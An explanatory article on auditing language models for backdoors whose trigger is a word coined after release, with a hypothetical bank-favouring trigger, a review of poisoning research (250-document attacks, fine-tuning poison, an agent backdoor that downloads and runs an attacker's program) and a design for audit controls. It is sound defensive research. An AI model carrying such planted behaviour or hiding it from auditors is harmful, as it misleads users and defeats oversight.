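# Auditing language models for planted responses to words coined after release

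## What does it mean to tie a response to a word that does not exist yet?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies build chatbots and software agents on such models. Anyone who supplies some of the text a model learns from can try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the developer did not intend and that stays hidden until a certain input appears. Auditors look for backdoors and other faults before a model is released, mostly by giving it inputs and reading its output.

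Suppose someone has planted a response that makes a model favour a certain savings bank whenever the word "velmorate" appears. The word is invented, and a web search for it returned only near-matches, such as drug names. At the time of the audit, nobody uses it in public. Eight months after release, it enters public use, say as a verb for moving savings from bank to bank to get the best interest rate. People start asking the model where they should velmorate, and its answers favour the planted bank. The auditors could have caught this in seconds by typing the word, but they had no reason to try it. There are about 5.4 trillion possible nine-letter strings in the English alphabet, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 170 years.

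For an auditor, a new word is any word, name or fixed phrase that enters public use after the model's release. Linguists call such a word a neologism.

### Training, cutoffs and tokens

A developer trains a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text, mostly from the web, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. Post-training then uses a smaller set of chosen examples and feedback to turn the model into a usable assistant. A snapshot is a stored, unchanging copy of the weights, and an audit before release examines one snapshot.

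The training cutoff, the date after which no text went into the training data, usually falls some time before release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a training cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for the newer Fable 5.2. A word coined in July 2026 would have been missing from Fable 5.1's training data, but an auditor could have typed it in August. Only words that first appear after release are unavailable both in the training data and to an auditor testing the model before release.

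A model may have more than one training cutoff, and developers don't always state one. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the pretraining data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026, while several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, state no cutoff in the documents the review covers. A model's own answer can also differ from its developer's. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the developer's cutoff for Claude 3 Opus as August 2023, but the model's own answer as 2021. Knowledge also tends to decline over a period rather than stop at one date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026 to locate the month in which a model's accuracy starts to fall and the month in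 which it reaches its lower level. A word that first appears eight months after release is safely beyond these uncertainties. A word that surfaced around the cutoff is a harder case, because the training data may include some early uses.

A model can process "velmorate" the first time a user types it because a program called a tokenizer first splits all text into tokens, which come from a fixed set and may be whole words or fragments. The most common way to build this set starts from single symbols and repeatedly joins the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text, so frequent words end up as one token. A word that nobody has used gets no token of its own, so "velmorate" might be split into "vel", "mor" and "ate". As Schaeffer and Koyejo explain in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), byte-level tokenizers begin with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit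 in which computers store text, so they can encode any string. Most current open models use a tokenizer of this kind or one that falls back to bytes. At worst, the model receives "velmorate" as nine single letters. This also means that someone planting a response can train a model on the word long before the public sees it.

### What a backdoor consists of, and what an audit tests

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. When the change is a backdoor, the input that sets it off is called the trigger and the behaviour that follows is called the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but some training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and have the model agree with the user. After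 training, the model rejects the suggestion that Peru's capital is Quito unless the question begins with that phrase.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

In the running example, T is "velmorate" and the target behaviour is biased but otherwise ordinary financial advice. This kind of commercial payload has precedents. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which training examples that mentioned chosen content led models to mention it in their answers.

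The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears. If 1,000 questions contain "velmorate" and 900 answers steer the user to the bank, the rate is 90 percent. But the bank may be a sensible recommendation anyway, so the rate means little unless it is compared with how often a clean model (a comparable model with no planted behaviour) names the same bank. A careful tester also checks how precise the backdoor is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures this as how often a model behaves normally when a similar-looking string replaces the trigger, as "velmorant" might replace "velmorate".

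Success rates from different papers are not always comparable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful command in small software agents and gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt. In their main results, they counted a success if any of the 32 attempts produced the command. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of producing it, the reported rate would be about 97 percent.

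An audit before release normally includes capability benchmarks, tests for known kinds of harmful output, and red teaming. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws. A backdoored model can pass all of these tests. Among the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained, the poisoned ones averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. Microsoft, whose researchers built a scanner for backdoors, calls testing for known behaviours "relatively straightforward" and considers assurance against unknown manipulation the more critical challenge. Khilar says that finding a trigger by testing would require guessing it.

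### Four routes to the same answer

A user who asks about velmorating and gets the favoured bank in reply cannot tell how the response came about. It could have happened in at least four ways, and an auditor's position is very different in each.

The trigger may be a reserved word, a string that the planter chose before release and that the public meets only later. Here the planter writes documents that connect "velmorate" with the bank, gets them into the training data, and months later launches the word in an advertising campaign. The word is therefore in the training data, but only in the planter's documents. The planter may not need many, since Souly and colleagues tied gibberish output to a rare string with 250 documents. The association is in the weights from the day of release, and anyone who typed the word would see the payload.

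A planter who cannot predict or control which word will catch on could use a category trigger, which is a class of inputs, defined by form or meaning, that a new word may later join. Poisoned text might favour the bank for every term that means switching savings accounts, or for every word that begins with "velm". In the notation above, "x contains T" becomes "x contains some member of the class". Hu and colleagues tried something close to this with file paths that contain a company's name, and the response carried over to paths that were not in the poisoned text. But each of those paths still contained the name, so the model had already seen the element that defined the class. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports experiments that were expected to show a model learning a broad structural pattern from one trigger, but the results pointed to something narrower.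 A category trigger also leaves a mark in the weights, and it gives the auditor an advantage that a reserved word does not, because the class already has members. A plain question about switching savings accounts could expose the response without using "velmorate".

An unfamiliarity trigger is activated when the model does not recognise a word. The planter trains the model to favour the bank whenever a question about money contains a term that the model does not know. "Velmorate" qualifies on the day it appears, as does every other word coined that year, but it may stop qualifying once a later version of the model has learned it. This method requires some internal difference between how the model processes known and unknown words, which training can use. If so, the response is in the weights and an auditor could trigger it with almost any made-up word. A user could also trigger it with a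 typing error or an unusual surname, which makes the planted response easy to notice.

The last route does not change the audited weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and very few pages mention a new word in its first weeks. If the bank has written most of them, a model with no planted behaviour may repeat their claims. NIST lists control over the documents and web pages a model takes in at run time as a separate attacker capability, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes research in which poisoning a very small number of entries in the reference database was enough to attack such a model, without any training. An update can have a similar effect when the developer trains a new snapshot on text written after the word appeared. The new snapshot's weights then contain the link to the bank, but the audited snapshot's weights do not, so no examination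 of the audited weights could have found it.

So the puzzle is hardest with the reserved word, where the weights contain a planted response that only one string, or a close variant, triggers.

### A new string and a new meaning

"Velmorate" is a new string of letters, but old words can also gain new meanings. Suppose savers start to say "harvest" instead. An auditor could have typed "harvest" before release and would have received answers about crops. If the planter had made the word alone a trigger, farmers would have seen the bank's name from the first day. To stay hidden, the response would have to appear only when "harvest" is used in a question about savings, which would make it a category trigger by meaning.

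A new meaning for an existing word is also harder to date than a new string. An investigator can search dated text for a new string's first appearance, allowing for earlier misspellings, surnames and private uses. But archives are full of "harvest", so someone has to read the examples and judge which sense each writer meant, and early uses are often ambiguous. Without a date for the meaning, it is difficult to show whether a model's odd response came before or after it. A fixed phrase made of old words, such as "quartz ledger", is easier because an archive search can date the combination much as it dates a single word.

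### Who could plant one

Someone who posts text on the web has the least control. In the scenario that Hu and colleagues study, this person writes documents and knows nothing about the model's design, its tokenizer, the rest of its data or its post-training. The developer decides whether a document enters the training data, but there are ways to improve the odds. NIST notes that some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The same person can also reach a model after release if it runs in a chatbot with a search tool, which reads the same web.

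A data contractor writes or labels examples for post-training, and so decides which answer goes with which question. *P2P* (2025), a paper on defences, assumes a developer who takes datasets from third parties or hands all the labelling to an adversary. Souly and colleagues think an adversary could infiltrate contractors, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

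An insider at the developer could control all of the training data, the source code and the weights, though NIST lists these kinds of control separately. The insider may also know which tests the auditors will run.

The publisher of altered open weights takes an openly available model, trains the response into it and releases the result. This planter controls all of that training, including the choice of trigger, but loses control once others download the model, because they may train it further. However, NIST cites research in which backdoors survived further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that training is expensive, which encourages people to reuse shared models, so one compromised copy can reach many users. They also mention that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident, in which case there is no planter in the usual sense.

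None of these people controls whether the public adopts the word. Backdoor attacks, as NIST describes them, require control over both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. A planter who relies on a reserved word depends on strangers to supply that input, and the payload never appears if they don't use the word. But if millions of them do, the backdoor is more likely to arouse suspicion, because the trigger is no longer rare in normal use and some of those people will compare the answers they got.

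## What does an untampered model do with a new word?

Suppose a user asks a clean model, "Where should I velmorate my savings?" The verb was not in the model's training data, but the rest of the question is about money, so a list of banks is a reasonable reply. The favoured bank may be on that list, especially if it is a large one. How often that happens depends on how models ordinarily respond to new words.

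### From word pieces to a guess

The model can use the pieces of the word and the sentence around it, but the pieces may not help. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Models still handle many such words well because they put the pieces back together internally.

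Every token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's hidden state, a long list of numbers, in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network adds information stored in the weights. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced how a small Llama 2 model uses these steps to process a word made of several tokens. In the first layers, attention carries the word's earlier tokens into the hidden state of its last token. Feedforward networks then add a stored representation of the whole word. To check that the last token's hidden state represented the whole word, the team inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64 percent of cases. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, later found that the same model merges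 the tokens of English words in a single early layer.

About 23 percent of the multi-token words could not be recovered as whole words from any layer, so the model's internal dictionary seems to have gaps even for existing words. "Velmorate" has no entry, and the model may use the entry for a similar-looking word instead. When Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted letters in ordinary words, the hidden state still matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 percent of cases. This helps the model handle typos, but the same process could make it represent a new word like an existing one. Two new words that share tokens also give the model partly identical input, so "velmorate" and "velmorant" are likely to draw similar guesses. However, words that look alike to people can be split into different tokens. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in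 LLMs*, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

Wrong guesses of this kind are easy to find in English. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) introduces NEO-BENCH, a benchmark built from 2,505 words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023. One model described an "angel shot", a coded request for help that a customer can make to a bartender, as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. Another translated "doomscrolling" into a Chinese phrase that means roughly "doom rolling".

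The team also took 100 sentences containing a new word and made a second version of each with an ordinary word instead. Commercial translation systems and OpenAI's chatbots of the time correctly translated 34 to 47 percent of the sentences with a new word into Chinese, and 67 to 73 percent of the sentences with an ordinary word. Those systems are now several generations old, but they also did worse on new words from before 2020, which were more likely to be in their training data. Zheng and colleagues point out that many new words are made of existing ones, so missing training data cannot be the whole explanation. The familiar meanings of those existing words can also lead a system to mistranslate the new one.

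### How many new words can models define?

Much more recent figures exist for Korean. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. They drew the test words from a list of 4,271 that their collection system, NEOTRACE, had dated by earliest known use, so they could score each model separately on words from before and after its cutoff.

Their benchmark has three comprehension tasks and two in which models coin words. In the definition task, a model receives a word, either alone or with one example sentence, and writes a one-sentence definition. A model from another company compares this with a reference definition, and only an exact match in meaning counts. In the choice task, the model sees a sentence with the new word removed and chooses from four options to fill the gap: the right word, another new word formed in the same way, a candidate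 that the collection system had rejected, and a near-synonym that clashes with the context. In the formation task, the model identifies how a word was built, for example as a compound, a blend or an abbreviation.

| Task | 13 proprietary models, before / after cutoff | 8 open-weight models, before / after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7% / 11.1% | 11.1% / 1.1% |
| Define it with one example sentence | 51.7% / 31.2% | 31.4% / 15.3% |
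| Choose the word that fits a sentence | 91.1% / 83.3% | 76.5% / 59.8% |
| Say how the word was formed | 53.9% / 48.5% | 26.5% / 27.1% |
| Say how it was formed, given its definition | 57.2% / 59.3% | 25.1% / 31.1% |

The decline starts before the cutoff. Kim and colleagues tested five models on words from different years, and each model could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words from its own cutoff year. A word with only a few months of public use in the training data may therefore be almost as unfamiliar to a model as one that appeared after the cutoff.

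In the choice task, models picked the right option 85.9 percent of the time even for words they could not define, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. This shows how much a model can infer about a word from the sentence around it. A clean model will therefore probably give a fluent, on-topic answer about velmorating, and an auditor cannot treat that fluency as a sign that someone put the word in the training data.

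The form of a word can matter just as much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 defined 51 to 62 percent of pre-cutoff words whose parts reveal the meaning, depending on the subject area, and 5 to 8 percent of pre-cutoff words whose parts do not. Misleading parts can lead a model to a confident error. Models read "naesegabul", which is short for a longer phrase, as a compound of two ordinary words that mean roughly "next life" and "advance payment". An acronym that spells an existing word, as in "taco trade", can mislead them in the same way.

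On 46 words that were too new for all three models tested, web search raised the share of exact definitions from 22 to 72 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, from 11 to 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 15 to 52 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A baseline measured without search therefore does not apply to a chatbot that uses it.

For an auditor, the main weakness of these results is that the scoring counted "don't know" as wrong, although the instructions allowed it. Proprietary models failed to define 89 percent of the later words alone, and these failures include partly correct answers, confident errors and admissions of ignorance, in unknown proportions. Only the answers that contain a guess could be mistaken for a planted response.

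The samples for the newest models are also small. GPT-5.6 sol was tested on 82 words from after its cutoff in the definition task, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and on only 22 in the choice task, so its perfect score there is weak evidence. The rise from 11.1 to 31.2 percent compares slightly different sets of words, because not every word had a checked example sentence. On the 53 post-cutoff words that GPT-5.6 sol was given both with and without a sentence, its rate rose from 23 to 42 percent, so the difference in words does not fully explain the improvement.

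A model may define a later word correctly because the word's parts reveal its meaning, or because its training data included an early use that the dating missed. Kim and colleagues left old words with new meanings out of KoAGE, so their figures do not apply to a case like "harvest".

### How often does a model explain something that does not exist?

Invented terms make guessing easier to measure, because any detailed explanation of them is wrong. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and submitted them to chatbots in two rounds. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the chatbots received no extra guidance in the first round, and in the second the prompt included a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

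The study covered six models and 300 cases (Medical Economics, 2025). The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Without the caution, the models treated the false detail as real in 50 to 82 percent of cases, according to BlackDoctor's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by False Medical Info*, though Medical Economics puts the highest rate at 83 percent. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the caution cut errors nearly in half.

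These were 2025 models, and newer ones may guess less. The cases also presented each invented term as an established fact, which invited the chatbot to accept it, but a user who asks where to velmorate also presents the word as real. Guessing rates varied widely between models, and a single line had a large effect, so an auditor cannot rely on a rate measured on another model or in another set-up. The company that runs a chatbot may add standing instructions, and a caution among them could halve the rate.

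The content of a guess matters as well as its frequency. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They graded the errors by severity because a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. An auditor could similarly separate replies that invent a meaning for "velmorate" from replies that tell the user to move money to a particular bank. A high rate of invented meanings is compatible with a clean model, but a high rate of recommendations for one bank needs to be compared with the rate for other words.

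### Does the model register that a word is unknown?

Even when a model confidently explains an unknown word, it may process that word differently from a known one. An unfamiliarity trigger can work only if there is such a difference. Researchers look for it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether an item is known, from a model's hidden states. They often report a probe's performance as AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unknown item as more likely to be unknown than a randomly chosen known one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

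Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words and made a matching set of nonwords by shuffling the words' tokens, keeping each token in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" stayed at the end. In the first layers, the hidden states of words and nonwords were nearly indistinguishable. By layer 13, a probe could tell them apart with 89 percent accuracy. Its errors tended to be rare, complex words such as "Unitarianism" and nonwords that closely resemble real words, such as "nonwith". Busigin and Pinter can also tell from the early layers whether the model has successfully merged a word's pieces, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97.

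More of the research concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one Llama 3.1 model with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features were active mostly on names the model could answer questions about, and others mostly on names it could not. The same features distinguished known from unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. In the smallest model, adding one letter to Michael Jordan's name ("Michael Joordan") was enough to activate the feature for unknown names.

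Ferrando and colleagues came closest to testing new words with 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs. The feature for unknown names was active on 53 percent of the titles in the smaller Gemma, 55 percent in the larger one and 76 percent in Llama. The feature for known names was active on 6, 22 and 13 percent, respectively. A quarter to a half of the new titles did not activate the "unknown" feature. Song titles often consist of ordinary words, so an odd string like "velmorate" might activate it more reliably, but the song results can't confirm that. The researchers also checked whether the features simply track how predictable each token is, and found almost no correlation on a large sample of web text.

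Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report an AUC of 1.000 for separating real things from invented ones in the smaller Gemma 2, from the fifth layer onwards. Their test set had 50 questions about real things and 50 about inventions such as the country of "Norlandia". These names look invented, and their spelling may partly explain this result, since the size of a name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83 percent correctly. In reply, the team notes that one component of the model could also separate obscure real names from common ones. Yet the model fabricated answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things. On a harder set, it refused 40 percent of the questions with obviously invented names, but only 13 percent of those where nothing but knowledge of the world would expose the invention,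 such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Each group had only 30 questions.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a related signal for whole questions. Its probes, which read the hidden state before the model begins its answer, separated questions the model could answer from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights and 0.890 for one with 31 billion. Question length and the popularity of the subject were much weaker predictors. The signal was weakest in the largest model, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend. Failing to answer a question is also different from failing to recognise a word in it, because a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measures familiarity with a name separately from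 reliability about the facts.

The internal difference that an unfamiliarity trigger needs does exist, at least in these fairly small models, but this doesn't show that training can attach a chosen behaviour to it. The signal for an unknown name evidently does not control the answer by itself. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction in the hidden state that best detected invented names was almost at right angles to the one that produced refusals. Pushing the hidden state along a detection direction reduced fabrication only partly in one version of the experiment and increased it in another.

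The results from Ferrando and colleagues are more encouraging for a planter. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma, the model refused almost every question, and in one example it declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. The effect was weaker in the other two models. Galeone and colleagues amplified a different feature, in a later layer, and saw no change in refusals, so the choice of feature seems to matter. Ferrando and colleagues had found their features in the base model, before post-training, and they suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism to make the model decline questions about unfamiliar names. If so, developers already routinely tie one behaviour to unfamiliarity, and a planter could plausibly tie another to it, though none of these teams tried to do so.

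But the "unknown" feature is too common to serve as a trigger by itself. On ordinary web text, it was active on 0.5 percent of tokens in the smaller Gemma and 2.6 percent in Llama. A planter would have to limit the payload to certain questions, such as those about savings.

### What the control words must include

After "velmorate" enters public use, an auditor who suspects a planted response can put invented words into the same questions and count how often the model mentions the bank. Most of these control words should match "velmorate" in capitalisation, grammatical role and number of tokens under that model's own tokenizer, so they should look like verbs. Shuffling the pieces of real words is a good way to make them. Kaplan and colleagues' probe had more trouble telling such nonwords from real words than it had with nonwords from a published database designed to look plausible to human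 readers. The auditor should also search for every candidate to check that nobody uses it.

Some control words should share pieces with "velmorate", as "velmorant" does, and others should share none. If the bank's name appears only in responses to words that share pieces, the cause may be an ordinary guess from the spelling or a category trigger defined by form. Running the same test on a clean model can help distinguish the two. The controls should also include a few invented words whose parts suggest moving savings, because models infer a word's meaning much more successfully when its parts reveal it.

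If the control group contained only invented words, the auditor would miss a trigger that responds to any unfamiliar word, because every control would set it off and "velmorate" would look normal. The control group must therefore also include familiar verbs such as "move" and "switch", along with rare real words and misspellings, which a model may process as unknown. If the suspect model recommends the bank more often as the words become less familiar, and a clean model does not, the auditor has found evidence of such a trigger.

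Each word should appear in the same set of questions, with and without an example sentence, and with search and any cautionary instruction held constant. Auditors should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer about one word and guesses about another will seem to favour the bank more for the second. The number of different control words matters more than the number of questions about each, because all the answers about one word share its peculiarities. "Velmorate" would draw the bank's name more often than each of 19 well-matched invented words by chance about one time in 20, or about one time in 100 if there were 99 such words.

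## How much training data ties a response to a rare string?

A model will name the bank more often in response to "velmorate" than to the control words only if some training text links "velmorate" to the bank. All of that text comes from the planter, because nobody else uses the word before release. Researchers have long considered this an advantage for the planter, since the ordinary uses of a common word compete with the planted one.

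### Why early attacks used rare words

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the weights of BERT, an early Google language model that people trained further for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The planted response had to survive this later training. They chose five two-letter strings as triggers, such as "cf" and "mn", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. They argued that a common word such as "the" would set off the planted response in unrelated text, where people would notice it. Later training would also overwrite the response, because every ordinary use of a word adjusts the weights connected with it, while the weights connected with a very rare string hardly change.

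In the main test on film reviews, the triggers made the model classify every negative review as positive. But the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, worked just as well. Spam emails were harder to disguise because they tend to contain strong signs that they are spam. The best attack that left normal accuracy intact made the model classify only 58 percent of them as legitimate. The rest of the input can therefore weaken a trigger's effect, as can the trigger's own ordinary uses.

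In *BadNL* (2020), another early set of experiments, most trigger words reached a success rate near 100 percent, and rarer words had only a slight advantage. When nearly everything works, though, differences between words are hard to see. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, looked instead for the smallest share of poisoned film reviews that pushed the success rate above 90 percent. For BERT, this share rose almost in a straight line with the word's frequency. With both shares in percent, their lower bound is roughly:

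minimum poisoned share = 0.092 × share of reviews containing the word + 0.15

Tying a response to a word that appears in 10 percent of reviews would require poisoning at least 1.07 percent of the training data, compared with 0.15 percent for a word that appears in none. "Velmorate" is like the unused word, which needs about a seventh as much poison. These numbers come from an old model with only two possible answers, so they do not carry over to a chatbot, but rarer words probably need less poison there too. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four adjectives from "strong" to "vigorous" at a fixed amount of poison, and the rarer ones took on the planted label more reliably.

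Even when a trigger is rare, the planted behaviour can appear without it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes tests of candidate triggers on a model with 8 billion weights. When the triggers were short medical phrases that are rare in general text, such as "presents to the emergency department", the behaviour also appeared on 28 to 29 percent of inputs without them. For long, formatted phrases the figure was 0 to 18 percent, even though parts of those phrases are more common. Length seemed to matter more than rarity. "Velmorate" is a single word, so the planted response might also appear in answers to other questions about savings, where an auditor could find it.

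### 250 documents at every size

Poisoning a fixed share of a large model's training data would take a huge amount of text. For example, 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly and colleagues therefore tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text or on the number of poisoned documents.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of size and amount of text, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and trained three models with each number of documents.

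The payload was gibberish, which the team measured by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where p_i is the probability of the i-th token given those before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

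The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training set. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not prevent the planted response.

Gibberish is an easy payload because almost any breakdown in the output counts as a success, whereas advice that favours a bank has to be fluent, answer the question and name the right bank. Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific payload, a switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the share.

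In one version of this experiment, a string that resembled the trigger also sometimes made the model switch to German, but this error almost disappeared after further training on clean text. Similarly, an early snapshot might respond with the bank's name to both "velmorate" and "velmorant", and the released one only to "velmorate".

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the same kind of payload in models with up to 24 billion weights. They identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for processing the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. They report that the two sets share three to six heads, depending on the model. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing circuits instead of forming new ones. If that is true of other payloads, a recommendation for a bank may be fairly easy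 to plant, since models already recommend banks, but none of these studies tested this.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data

A data contractor works with the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. To study this case, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate. In another version, where the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent at all three dataset sizes tested.

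The team fitted a curve to the Llama results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this curve, reaching a rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas would fit the data too. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. When the team cut it to a sixteenth in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent rose from 20 to 90. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an outsider who plants examples usually won't know it.

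Clean data can even strengthen a planted response. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name "Michael", and each answer was an outdated American bird name from an 1838 book. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1 percent of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. When the team added 20,000 clean examples with other people's names and current bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 percent and stayed low for other names.

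In the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. The clean examples show the task without the name and without those answers, which leaves the name as the explanation. The team expresses this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

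Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3 percent without clean data and rises to 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

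The planter's documents combine a question about savings with the word "velmorate". The web has plenty of other text about savings that contains neither the word nor a preference for the bank. Training on that text as well could lead a model to connect the bank with the word rather than with savings in general, which would make the response stronger and harder to notice.

This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones, and general instructions had no effect in the bird experiment. In a related experiment, very large amounts of clean data weakened the response again when the poisoned examples became so sparse that many training steps contained none. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude it is harmless.

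### Ordinary strings worked better in an agent

The results of Hu and colleagues are surprising if rare strings make the best triggers. They trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that write commands for a computer to run. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1 percent of the training text. The planted response was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. The rare trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, and the ordinary one was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could turn up naturally in a user's request.

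| Model size | Ordinary string: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary string: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. For the rare string in the largest model, the rate in 32 tries ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent across runs. Even the highest of these rates was far below the lowest rate for the ordinary string, which was 87.9 percent.

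The rare string also worked unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8 percent chance of producing the payload on each try, about 44 percent of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5 percent did, so the successes must have clustered on a small group of prompts. Even with the right string, a tester who tried it once on each of a few prompts could easily miss the response.

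The comparison has a serious weakness because the two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where a command that downloads and runs something is a plausible answer. The punctuation marks appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files were last changed, where such a command did not fit the request. The team had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything from these tasks. A clean model never produced the command in either setting, so the setup requests alone did not cause it, but they may have made the command much easier to trigger. A fair test would put both strings into the same requests.

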